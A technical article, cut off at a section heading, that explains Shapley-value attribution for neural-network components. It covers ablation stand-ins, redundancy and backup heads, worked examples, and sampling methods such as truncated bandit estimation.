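# Shapley values for neural-network components, and what goes wrong when accuracy or loss is the payoff

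## The Shapley value and the idea of removing parts of a network

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as having become a central solution concept of that theory, with applications in economics and politics. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys machine-learning uses in which the members are input features, training examples or the models in an ensemble. Another line of work treats the parts of a single trained neural network as the members, and the network's accuracy or loss as what they earn together.

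A neural network computes its output through layers of simple numerical units, with weights learned during training. A component is any part of the network that researchers score as one unit, such as a single neuron, a filter in an image network (which scans the image for some pattern), an attention head in a language model (which moves information between positions in the text) or a whole layer. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the network labels correctly, and loss is a penalty that grows as its predictions get worse.

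In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) asked how much each filter contributes to the performance of Inception-v3, a trained image classifier with 17,216 filters and a reported accuracy of 78.1 percent. They wanted one number per filter, with the numbers adding up to the performance of the whole network. Training does not provide these numbers. A filter's weights determine what it computes from its inputs, but its effect on accuracy depends on what every later filter does with the result. The usual way to measure that effect is to remove the filter and measure the network's accuracy again.

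### Ablation and the leave-one-out effect

Ablation means removing a component's effect by replacing its output with a stand-in. The simplest stand-in is zero. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) implements this by multiplying the component's output by a gate, which is either 1 or 0, before it reaches the rest of the network. Setting the gate to 0 removes the component's direct contribution, and also its indirect effects, because later layers then receive a signal that lacks it. Ghorbani and Zou instead fix a filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. The filter then carries no information about the particular image, but the average signal leaving its layer is unchanged. A third option is to use the component's output on a different input, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does with language models.

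The learned weights stay fixed throughout. Ghorbani and Zou's reason is that even light retraining after each removal would take too much computation. Retraining would also measure how well the other components can learn to do without the missing one, rather than what it contributes to the network as it stands.

Neuroscientists have long reasoned in the same way from brain lesions to the functions of brain regions. *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (Stier, Gianini and colleagues, 2018) cites Mozer's skeletonization, a method for shrinking networks that scored a component by the difference in training error with and without it. Such a score is a leave-one-out effect. If $N$ is the set of all components and $m(S)$ is the measured performance when only the components in $S$ are working, the leave-one-out effect of component $i$ is $m(N) - m(N \setminus \{i\})$, the drop in performance when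 only $i$ is removed.

### Redundant components

Suppose that two components, P and Q, do the same job and that either one is enough. In this hypothetical network, accuracy is 0.90 with either or both components and 0.50, or chance, with neither. Removing only one does not change accuracy, because the other is still there, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. Anyone who relied on these effects alone to decide what to remove would delete both components and reduce accuracy to chance.

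Real networks behave like this often enough to matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2-small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a drink, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name to the output. The right name outscores the wrong one by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

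Gong and colleagues also prove that the difficulty extends beyond ablation scores. They construct a model in which a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score computed from those measurements on the intact model can distinguish them. In GPT-2-small the backups are not perfectly dormant, but single ablation still identifies them poorly. It ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head with probability about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

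A backup component may already be active before another component is removed. McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. When they removed layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer and partly made up for the missing layer. They had not expected this from a model trained without dropout, which switches units off at random during training so that the network learns to cope. Compensation is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it for many heads in the later layers of several models, and found that removing such a head still causes a small but noticeable change in the output. So leave-one-out effects in language models tend to be too small rather than exactly zero.

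Removing heads can understate their importance, by an amount that varies widely. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed from each of several models the five heads most specialized in continuing a repeated sequence. The models lost between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of what they gain from repetition, with GPT-2-large losing the least. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed heads one at a time in models that answer questions about images and found no significant change for most samples. Its method therefore removes many heads at once, three quarters of them in the main experiments.

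In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a network small enough to study thoroughly to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. They then silenced its neurons one at a time and in many combinations. Silencing neuron 0 alone had little effect, but it was the most influential neuron in the network by Shapley value, which averages a neuron's effect over combinations. Single lesions identified nodes 4 and −5 as harmful, whereas the Shapley analysis identified node −4.

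A separate result gives some reason to distrust the single lesions here. Cutting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself hurt play more than cutting any other connection, yet silencing the whole neuron, including that connection, did no visible harm. Because this is one tiny network, the result shows that the two rankings can differ greatly but is little evidence of how often they do.

### Components as players in a game

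Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) studied gene knockouts in yeast and neurons in worms. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, they observed that experiments that remove arbitrary sets of components are essentially equivalent to a coalitional game. They built on a method that Keinan and others had already applied to a model of how the lamprey swims.

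The players in the game are the network's $n$ components, which form the set $N$. A coalition $S$ is a set of components left working while the others are absent, and the network that remains is a subnetwork. A payoff function $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition. Game theorists call $v$ the characteristic function and normally require the empty coalition to have zero payoff, $v(\varnothing) = 0$.

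Accuracy does not meet that requirement unaided, because a network with every player removed still produces some output and still gets some answers right. This leftover performance, $m(\varnothing)$, is the baseline. Stier and colleagues subtract it and define the payoff as

$$v(S) = m(S) - m(\varnothing).$$

In other designs, the payoff with no players is zero without any adjustment. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) treats the neurons of one layer as the players. The network adds up their outputs, and the payoff is zero by construction when all of them are removed.

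The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in payoff when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. It can differ between coalitions. For example, P contributes 0.40 to the empty coalition and 0 to the coalition that already contains Q. The leave-one-out effect is a player's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the other players. The problem with P and Q comes from using only that coalition.

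### The formula in two forms

Shapley's answer is to average. Imagine the players entering an empty room one by one in a random order, and credit each with whatever the payoff gains or loses at the moment of entry. The Shapley value of player $i$ is its average credit over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right],$$

where $\pi$ runs over the orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who precede $i$ in $\pi$. For the redundant pair there are two orders. P earns 0.40 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which makes its value 0.20. Q gets the same, and together they account for the full 0.40 that the leave-one-out effects missed.

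Many orders put the same set of players ahead of $i$, and grouping them gives the second form. If exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$, they can arrive in $|S|!$ ways, and the players after $i$ can arrive in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways. Hence

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \gamma(|S|)\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr), \qquad \gamma(s) = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!},$$

where the sum runs over all coalitions $S$ that do not contain $i$, and $\gamma(s)$ is the weight of a coalition with $s$ members.

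The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry instead sums over the coalitions that contain $i$, with $(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!$ in the numerator, which gives the same result.

Ghorbani and Zou write the weights in a more readable form. They average a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of each size, then average the results over the $n$ possible sizes. Every size from 0 to $n-1$ therefore gets a total weight of $1/n$. There is only one coalition of size $n-1$ without $i$, so the leave-one-out effect has weight $1/n$, and so does the payoff of $i$ on its own. In a network with a hundred components, 99 percent of the weight goes to marginal contributions measured with at least one component besides $i$ missing.

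*Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (Stier, 2024) recounts a standard textbook game with two redundant players and one indispensable player. Players 1 and 2 each make right-hand gloves, and player 3 makes left-hand gloves. A coalition earns 1 if it can sell a pair and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives player 3 a value of 1 and the others 0, because players 1 and 2 can replace each other. The Shapley value instead averages what each player adds over the six orders in which they can arrive. Player 3 adds 1 whenever someone has arrived before it, which happens in four orders, so its value is 2/3. Player 1 adds 1 only in the order 3, 1, 2, so its value is 1/6, and the same reasoning gives player 2 a value of 1/6.

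### The axioms

Shapley proved that averaging over orders is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The properties also hold when the payoff is accuracy or loss, but this has to be proved because Shapley's original setting was narrower.

Efficiency requires the values to add up to what the whole group earns:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing),$$

which is simply $v(N)$ when the empty coalition is worth zero. In each single order the credits run from the empty network to the full one without gaps, so they add up to this difference, and so does their average. Fakhar and Hilgetag rely on efficiency when they read a value of 80, in a network that scores 337, as about 23 percent of its performance. Strictly, that reading assumes that the network with everything silenced would score nothing. In a task with a thousand classes the baseline is near zero and the point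 hardly matters, but with two classes it can be half the scale.

Under the symmetry axiom, two players get the same value if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. Formally, if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S \subseteq N \setminus \{i, j\}$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. The condition depends only on the payoff, so two filters can satisfy it even if they are in different layers and have quite different weights.

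A null player, such as a neuron whose parameters are all zero, never changes a coalition's payoff. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$. The condition covers all coalitions, so it distinguishes a backup from a useless part. P has a leave-one-out effect of zero but is not a null player, because it adds 0.40 when Q is absent.

Additivity concerns two games with the same players and different payoffs $v$ and $w$. Playing both at once should earn each player the sum of what it earns in each:

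$$\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w).$$

Accuracy on a test set is an average over test examples, so a component's Shapley value for the whole set is the average of its values for the individual examples. Ghorbani and Zou imagine several hospitals that use the same model but are not allowed to share patient data. Each hospital could compute the values on its own patients' data and share only the values, which could then be combined to give the correct values for all the patients.

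### A worked example

This example uses an invented network, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. The network has three components, A, B and C, and sorts inputs into two classes. With all three removed, its accuracy is 0.50, the level expected from guessing. Each payoff is the network's accuracy minus this baseline.

| Components working | Accuracy $m(S)$ | Payoff $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
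| none | 0.50 | 0 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A, C | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B, C | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A, B, C | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Three players can arrive in six orders. In the order A, C, B, A raises the payoff from 0 to 0.20, C then lowers it to 0.05, and B raises it to 0.35. The credits are 0.20 for A, −0.15 for C and 0.30 for B.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
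|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| B, A, C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B, C, A | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| C, A, B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.15 | 1.15 | −0.20 |
| Shapley value (sum ÷ 6) | 0.192 | 0.192 | −0.033 |

Every row adds up to 0.35, and so do the three values, apart from rounding. A and B are symmetric and get equal shares. The subset form gives the same answer for C. Its weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two:

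$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-0.15) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-0.15) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.05) \approx -0.033.$$

The leave-one-out effects come from the last four rows of the payoff table. Each is the full network's payoff, 0.35, minus the payoff of the other two components. The effects are 0.30 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.05 for C, which add up to 0.65, nearly twice the full network's payoff. For A and B, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect differ in size but have the same sign. C has a negative Shapley value but a positive leave-one-out effect, so pruning every component with a negative Shapley value would remove C and lower the network's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.80.

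## How a trained network is turned into a game

Before computing Shapley values for a network, a researcher has to decide which parts are the players, how to remove a player, whether to retrain each subnetwork, and what to measure as the payoff. The Shapley axioms don't settle these choices, so two people can apply the same formula to the same network and get different rankings of its parts without either making a mistake.

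### From brain lesions to language models

The method grew out of efforts to identify what individual neurons do in small networks that control simulated creatures. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* describes a forerunner, functional contribution analysis, which lesions several neurons at a time. It then fits one contribution per neuron to predict, as accurately as possible, how the creature will perform after new combinations of lesions. These predictions were much better than those based on single lesions, but predictive accuracy was the only justification for the contributions.

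Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, used Shapley's formula instead, so that the axioms determined the contributions. They called the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, or MSA. In its first form, MSA required the performance under every combination of lesions, which biologists can rarely measure. Kaufman and colleagues had results for 21 of the 32 combinations of five yeast genes, and for only 31 of the 256 combinations of eight pairs of worm neurons. They trained a regression model on the measured combinations to predict the others, so 88 percent of the payoffs in the worm game were predictions. In cross-validation, the model explained 65 to 80 percent of the variance in the worm data.

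Any combination of elements in an artificial network can be run, but a large network has too many combinations to run them all. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), by the same group as the 2004 paper, introduced variants of MSA for larger systems and applied them to food-foraging controllers with up to 100 neural elements.

Engineers then used the idea to shrink networks. According to Stier and colleagues, Leon in 2014 deleted the neurons with the lowest Shapley values from networks trained on five small problems, each of which needed at most four hidden neurons. His payoff combined a correlation coefficient with an error measure, a choice he did not explain in depth. Stier and colleagues treated the design of the game as a separate subject from pruning. Two years later, Ghorbani and Zou scored every filter of a full-sized image classifier.

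A group around Claus Hilgetag, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, has since changed the game's payoff. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) divides a network's output signal, rather than a performance score, among its neurons. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extends this to outputs with thousands of values, such as images.

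| Work | Players | What happens to absent players | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | 5 yeast genes; 8 pairs of worm neurons | gene knockout; laser ablation | survival after ultraviolet light; movement towards a chemical |
| Stier and colleagues | 40 hidden neurons of a digit classifier | left out of the computation | accuracy minus baseline |
| Ghorbani and Zou | 17,216 filters | output fixed at its mean | accuracy, and several alternatives |
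| Fakhar and Hilgetag | 19 neurons, or 51 connections | connections cut | score in an arcade game |
| Dixit and colleagues | neurons, experts and units of an image generator | output set to zero | the output itself |

### Choosing the players

The players can be any parts of the network that do not overlap. Neurons, filters, attention heads and layers are common choices. In some language models, the players can also be experts, which are parallel blocks within a layer, only a few of which process any given piece of text. Stier and colleagues recommend choosing parts of the same kind, because mixing neurons with whole layers, for instance, makes the game harder to interpret.

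Using larger parts of the network as players leaves far fewer coalitions to measure. The 12 layers of GPT-2-small form 4,096 coalitions, few enough to measure one by one, while its 144 attention heads form about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

But the value of a large part, such as a layer, is generally not the sum of the values of its pieces, such as the layer's neurons. In the glove game, the two redundant players together get 1/3. If they are merged into one player, that player gets 1/2, because the two remaining players need each other equally.

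A common shortcut is to score the neurons of one layer and leave every other layer intact. The layer's neurons can then be treated as inputs and scored with any method for scoring a model's inputs. Ghorbani and Zou object that this ignores interactions with neurons elsewhere. Suppose that the redundant components P and Q are in different layers. In a game played only in P's layer, Q is always present, so P adds nothing to any coalition. P is therefore a null player with value zero, and so is Q when its own layer is scored. For this pair, the Shapley values make the same error as leave-one-out effects. McGrath and colleagues observed compensation between layers 18 and 20 of a language model, which suggests that such pairs exist in practice.

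The totals change too. If $L$ is the set of neurons in the layer, the single-layer game has the payoff $v_L(T) = v(T \cup (N \setminus L))$ for each $T \subseteq L$, and efficiency gives

$$\sum_{i \in L} \phi_i(v_L) = v(N) - v(N \setminus L).$$

In a single-layer game, the values add up to the drop in payoff from removing the whole layer. If removing any one of ten layers reduces the network to its baseline, the values from ten such games add up to ten times the network's payoff. Values from different layers are then not shares of a common total. Stier and colleagues avoid this problem in their digit experiments because their networks have only one hidden layer.

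Any component that is not a player is present in every coalition, and the players get credit for what they achieve with its help. Fakhar and Hilgetag used a separate network to compress the Space Invaders screen into a few numbers for the network that played the game. They never lesioned the compressing network, so it received none of the credit for the 337 points.

They also scored the same small network twice, first with its neurons as players and then with its connections. In the second game, neuron 0's high value came from its connection to itself, while the connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a clearly negative value. Neuron 0 is the output for taking no action; neuron −4 excites it, and the self-connection inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection lets neuron 0 dominate, and the network stops acting. Cutting the connection from −4 as well restores play. Silencing neuron 0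 entirely did no visible harm because the neuron game treats the useful self-connection and the disruptive connection from −4 as one player, so both were cut at once.

### Removing the absent players

In a plain chain of layers, removing a whole layer cuts every later layer off from the input, so every coalition without that layer gets only the baseline payoff. Shapley's formula was designed for players who can work together in any combination, and Stier and colleagues point out that many combinations of network parts are not meaningful. They mention a possible extension to communication games, in which a network structure determines which coalitions can operate. For games between layers, they propose skip connections that carry an absent layer's input directly to the next layer.

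In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum through a residual connection, so a layer that outputs zero leaves the sum unchanged. An attention head whose gate is set to 0 also adds nothing to the sum, so a list of gates, one per head, specifies which heads are in the coalition.

Setting an output to zero also removes its average level, so it is not always the same as leaving the output out. An invented classifier with two components shows how much the choice between zero and the mean can matter. It chooses class 1 if the components' outputs add up to more than 5, and class 2 otherwise. Component A outputs 5 for every input. Component B outputs 1 for inputs from class 1 and −1 for inputs from class 2. The complete network is therefore always right, and because the two classes are equally common, the mean output of B is 0.

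| Components working | Accuracy if absent outputs are zero | Accuracy if absent outputs are means |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A, B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values | A 0.25, B 0.25 | A 0, B 0.50 |

A and B are equally important when removed outputs are replaced with zeros, but when they are replaced with their means, A is a null player and B gets all the credit. A's output is always 5, so it carries no information about the input, but the decision rule depends on it. Zeroing measures the effect of removing an output entirely, whereas using the mean measures the effect of removing only its variation with the input. The mean is therefore better here for finding which components distinguish the classes.

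The mean also has weaknesses. It can be a value that the component never produces, as with B, whose output is always 1 or −1, and it depends on the images over which it is taken. McGrath and colleagues avoided impossible values by using the component's output on a different input. That output can give the network evidence for the wrong answer, and if loss is the payoff, misleading evidence can worsen the payoff more than missing evidence does. Fakhar and Hilgetag mention adding noise to a neuron as an alternative to disabling it.

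### Signals that never occurred in training

Training adjusts each component to the signals it receives from the complete network. Removing one filter out of thousands barely changes those signals, but removing half of the filters can give the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The layers' responses may then have little to do with their function in the complete network. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so about half of the weight falls on subnetworks that lack at least half of the components.

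A marginal contribution measured in such a subnetwork combines the work the component does in the trained network with its effect on how abnormal the signals are. This effect depends on the stand-in, and it accounts for all of A's 0.25 in the example above.

Researchers studying evolved controllers encountered this problem early. A neuron's contribution depended strongly on how the lesion disrupted its activity. When they replaced complete removal with a controlled amount of noise, they predicted performance under lesions more accurately with weaker noise. But weak noise keeps the signals close to normal, so it does not show what happens when a component is gone, which one must know to find a backup.

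Replacing outputs with their means does not prevent performance from collapsing in large networks. Ghorbani and Zou report that small subnetworks of their classifiers have negligible performance. They therefore remove filters one by one from the complete network, stop measuring once performance falls below a threshold, and count the remaining marginal contributions as zero. This cut the computation by close to nine tenths, which implies that performance was typically gone after they had removed roughly a tenth of the filters.

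An early collapse undermines the main advantage of the Shapley value over leave-one-out effects. Suppose that a large network needs component R and at least one of the interchangeable components P and Q. This is the glove game again, with a payoff of 1 for a working network. Now add a collapse: the network also stops working once a tenth of its components are gone, whichever they are. The position of each component in a random order of removal can be treated as a random number between 0 and 1. R gets the credit if its position $u$ comes before the collapse and P and Q are not both gone, which has probability $1 - u^2$. P gets the credit if Q is already gone, with probability $u$, and R is still there, with probability $1 - u$. Hence

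$$\phi_R = \int_0^{0.1} (1 - u^2)\,du \approx 0.0997, \qquad \phi_P = \int_0^{0.1} u(1 - u)\,du \approx 0.0047.$$

With an upper limit of 1 instead of 0.1, the integrals give the familiar values of 2/3 for R and 1/6 for P, so R's value is four times P's. With the collapse, it is 21 times P's. The network usually collapses before both P and Q have been removed, so their values barely reflect their joint importance. The other components, none of which has any special function, share the remaining 89 percent of the payoff evenly. Real networks fail more gradually than this one, so the figures illustrate the direction of the error, not its size.

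### Training each subnetwork again

Retraining each subnetwork would let the remaining components adjust to their changed inputs, but the Shapley values would then describe what a network can learn rather than what its components do in the original network.

If each subnetwork is trained from scratch, Shapley values can't distinguish between neurons in the same fully connected layer. In a classifier with one such layer of 40 hidden neurons, removing neuron 7 leaves the same architecture as removing neuron 12, so the two versions reach the same accuracy, apart from chance in training. Only the number of neurons affects the payoff, so all 40 are symmetric players and, by efficiency, each receives 1/40 of the total. Stier and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the number of neurons on handwritten digits, training each network for 50 passes through the data. Mean accuracy was 78.6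 percent with three hidden neurons, 91.7 percent with seven and 93.2 percent with ten. Training from scratch can still compare parts whose place in the architecture differs, such as layers of different widths.

In their pruning experiments, Stier and colleagues kept the weights fixed while they computed the Shapley values. They retrained the network only after deleting neurons, and then for two passes. As long as more than about twelve of the 40 neurons were left, the choice of which neurons to delete made little difference to accuracy after retraining. A neuron can therefore have a high value in the trained network and still be easy to replace.

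Biologists cannot separate the two questions so neatly, because a living brain may reorganize after a lesion. Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that their artificial network could not reorganize, so none of the effects they found came from adaptation.

Dropout offers a compromise, since it exposes a network to missing parts during its original training. Ghorbani and Zou trained two versions of SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, to detect gender from faces. For one version, they switched off each filter with probability one half during training. That version was slightly less accurate, at 95.0 percent against 98.0, but it tolerated the loss of filters better and its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero. They suggest that dropout makes filters more redundant. Getting used to incomplete signals would also make the network more robust, and the experiment does not distinguish between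 the two explanations.

### What the payoff measures

The payoff can be any number computed from a network's behaviour. Besides overall accuracy, Ghorbani and Zou used the share of images of one class, such as zebras, that the network recognizes. They also used the success rate of an attacker who makes tiny changes to images, minus the accuracy on unchanged images. Across the filters of Inception-v3, the Shapley values for this attack payoff had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with those for accuracy, so a filter's importance depends on which payoff is used.

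The worm data show the same dependence. Kaufman and colleagues scored the eight pairs of neurons for movement towards each of four chemicals. One pair, called ASE, was the most important for all four, but the importance of the others varied with the chemical.

The payoff also depends on the data used to measure it, so a filter can rank highly because it happens to help with the images in one sample. Ghorbani and Zou guarded against this by splitting 50,000 ImageNet images equally between validation and testing. Some payoffs are also random. A Space Invaders score varies from game to game, so Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged the scores from 16 games for each combination of lesions.

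A payoff can also be computed from a single input. Accuracy on one image is either 0 or 1, so a filter's marginal contribution is 1 if adding it corrects the answer, −1 if adding it makes a correct answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. Its Shapley value for that image is the share of orders in which it corrects the answer minus the share in which it makes the answer wrong. A filter whose average value over a test set is near zero may do almost nothing, or it may help with many images and do equal harm on others, and only the single-image values distinguish these cases.

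### Dividing up the output itself

A performance score reduces the network's behaviour to one number before Shapley values are computed. Fakhar and colleagues skipped this step and used the output signal as the payoff. If $f_S(x)$ is the output for input $x$ when only the components in $S$ are working, the contribution of component $i$ is the average of $f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)$ over all orderings of the components, where $S$ is the set of components that come before $i$. Each contribution has as many entries as the output, and the contributions add up to $f_N(x) - f_\varnothing(x)$ at every point.

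In the first experiment, 30 sine waves fed a single artificial neuron. When the neuron added them up, each wave's contribution was the wave itself. When the neuron passed the sum through the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, each wave's contribution was distorted in a way that depended on the other waves. For example, if two inputs both equal 1, the first one added raises the output from 0 to 0.762, and the second raises it only to 0.964. Averaged over both orders, each input contributes 0.482, less than the 0.762 it would produce alone.

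Fakhar and colleagues then applied the method to a recurrent network of 36 neurons that had learned to continue a chaotic time series. A neuron's recorded activity was a poor guide to its contribution. One neuron's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it contributed considerably to the output because later operations amplified its signal. They suggested applying the method next to a network that generates pictures. Each neuron's contribution would then also be a picture, and they wondered whether it would show a distinct feature such as a cat's ears.

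Dixit and colleagues ran that experiment and two others, and they call the contributions Shapley Modes. They studied small classifiers of handwritten digits, the experts of the language model Mixtral-8x7B, and a generative adversarial network that generates images of faces. In the digit classifiers, regularization, which discourages large weights during training, concentrated the computation in a few highly influential neurons. In Mixtral they found experts that specialize in particular languages. In the face generator they report the reverse of the hierarchy in image classifiers, where early layers encode simpler features than later ones.

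The modes are computed by setting the outputs of removed units to zero, so a unit that mainly supplies a constant signal can receive a large mode, just as A received half of the payoff in the invented classifier. A mode also doesn't show whether a unit's change to the output is an improvement. Because Shapley values are additive, the modes can be combined into values for weighted sums of the outputs, such as the score for one class minus the score for another. They cannot be converted into values for accuracy, which depends on which score is largest and so needs its own game. The same runs of the lesioned network can supply the payoffs for both games.

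## Estimating the values from sampled subnetworks

Shapley's formula gives every coalition a non-zero weight, so an exact calculation needs the payoff of each one. Each component is either present or absent, so $n$ components form $2^n$ coalitions. If one measurement takes a tenth of a second, measuring all 4,096 coalitions of layers in a 12-layer network takes about seven minutes. Doing the same for the 40 hidden neurons of Stier and colleagues' digit classifier would take almost 3,500 years. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that exact computation is NP-hard, so a shortcut that works for every game is unlikely. Researchers therefore measure some of the subnetworks and estimate the values from those.

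### Random orders

The simplest method, permutation sampling, follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders. Kolpaczki and colleagues trace it to 2009 work by Castro and others.

1. Put the $n$ components in a random order.
2. Measure the complete network.
3. Remove the components one by one in that order and measure the network after each removal. Credit each component with the drop in performance when it goes.
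4. Repeat with new random orders and average each component's credits.

Removing components from the complete network in a random order works as well as adding them to the empty one, because the reverse of a random order is also random. After the first measurement, each order requires $n$ more and gives one marginal contribution for each of the $n$ components, since the measurement taken after one removal is also the measurement before the next.

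The estimates are unbiased. After $m$ orders, the standard error for component $i$ is $\sigma_i / \sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its marginal contributions across orders. Reducing the standard error by a factor of ten therefore takes a hundred times as many orders. Because of efficiency, the estimates sum to the correct total even after one order, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

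Stier and colleagues tried permutation sampling on two artificial games, one with nearly equal contributions and one modelled on voting in the United Nations Security Council, and concluded that it needs at least 100 orders. They also tried drawing random subsets and weighting each by its coefficient in Shapley's formula, which needed at least 500 subsets.

If the subset method draws all subsets with equal probability, it rarely samples the smallest and largest coalitions, which carry much of the Shapley weight. For one of 40 neurons, half of the weight belongs to coalitions with fewer than 10 or more than 29 of the other neurons, and a sample of 500 subsets usually contains none of these. The Security Council game has no negative values, because adding a vote never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, so it can't be used to measure how many samples it takes to detect a negative value.

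### The truncated bandit algorithm

Going through SqueezeNet's 2,976 filters in one order takes 2,976 measurements. Ghorbani and Zou mainly wanted to know which filters matter most, so they used their measurements on the filters whose place in the ranking was still in doubt. Choosing which filters to keep measuring is a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler's choice of which slot machines to keep trying. Their method, Truncated Multi Armed Bandit Shapley, combines this approach with the early truncation described above. It looks for the $k$ filters with the largest values, as follows.

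1. Mark every filter as undecided.
2. Draw a random order and remove filters from the complete network in that order, sampling marginal contributions only for undecided filters. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, count the remaining contributions in that order as zero.
3. Update the mean and variance of each sampled filter's contributions, and compute a confidence interval for its value.
4. Find the $k$-th largest mean. A filter stays undecided only if this number lies inside its interval, more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ from either end.
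5. Stop when no filter is undecided.

Ghorbani and Zou set $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. On SqueezeNet, plain permutation sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit algorithm needed 8.7 percent as many on average and fewer than 10,000 for most filters, though a small group of filters with values close to the hundredth-ranked value still needed many. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988, so stopping early barely changed the ranking.

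The elevenfold saving partly reflects how cautious the stopping rule is. Half the width of each confidence interval is the sum of two terms, and one of them, $\frac{7R}{3}\ln(2/\delta)/(t-1)$, doesn't depend on how much the contributions vary. Here $t$ is the number of samples, $\delta$ the permitted probability of error and $R$ the assumed range of the contributions, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1. They give $\delta$ as both 0.1 and 0.05. This term alone takes about 70,000 samples to fall to 0.0001 if $\delta$ is 0.1, and about 86,000 if it is 0.05. Plain sampling needs at least that many samples for every filter, even one that never changes the accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou themselves call the bounds pessimistic, because the values agreed so well long before the bounds allowed plain sampling to stop.

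The number of measurements may also fall by less than the number of samples. Sampling one filter's contribution on its own takes two measurements, one with the filter and one without, whereas working through a complete ordering of the filters takes about one measurement per filter.

The reported run on Inception-v3 had 3,000 iterations and took 21 hours on 100 machines. If that is the total number of orders, the final range term was about 0.0023, 23 times the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The hundredth filter lies at the centre of its interval, so it remains undecided until half the interval's width is no more than $\varepsilon$. On those figures, the run can't have met the algorithm's stopping rule, and the filters near the hundredth place aren't guaranteed to belong there. This matters little for the few filters at the very top.

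Later work on input features has made the guarantee its main aim. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) keeps sampling until it can certify the top $K$ at a chosen error rate. In every setting where its two algorithms finished within the budget, the observed error rate stayed below the chosen one. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) compares players on the same coalition. For four players, it measures five coalitions and obtains one marginal contribution for each player. Because all four share the randomly chosen coalition, chance disturbs their ranking less than it would if each player had a separate draw.

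### Choosing subnetworks more carefully

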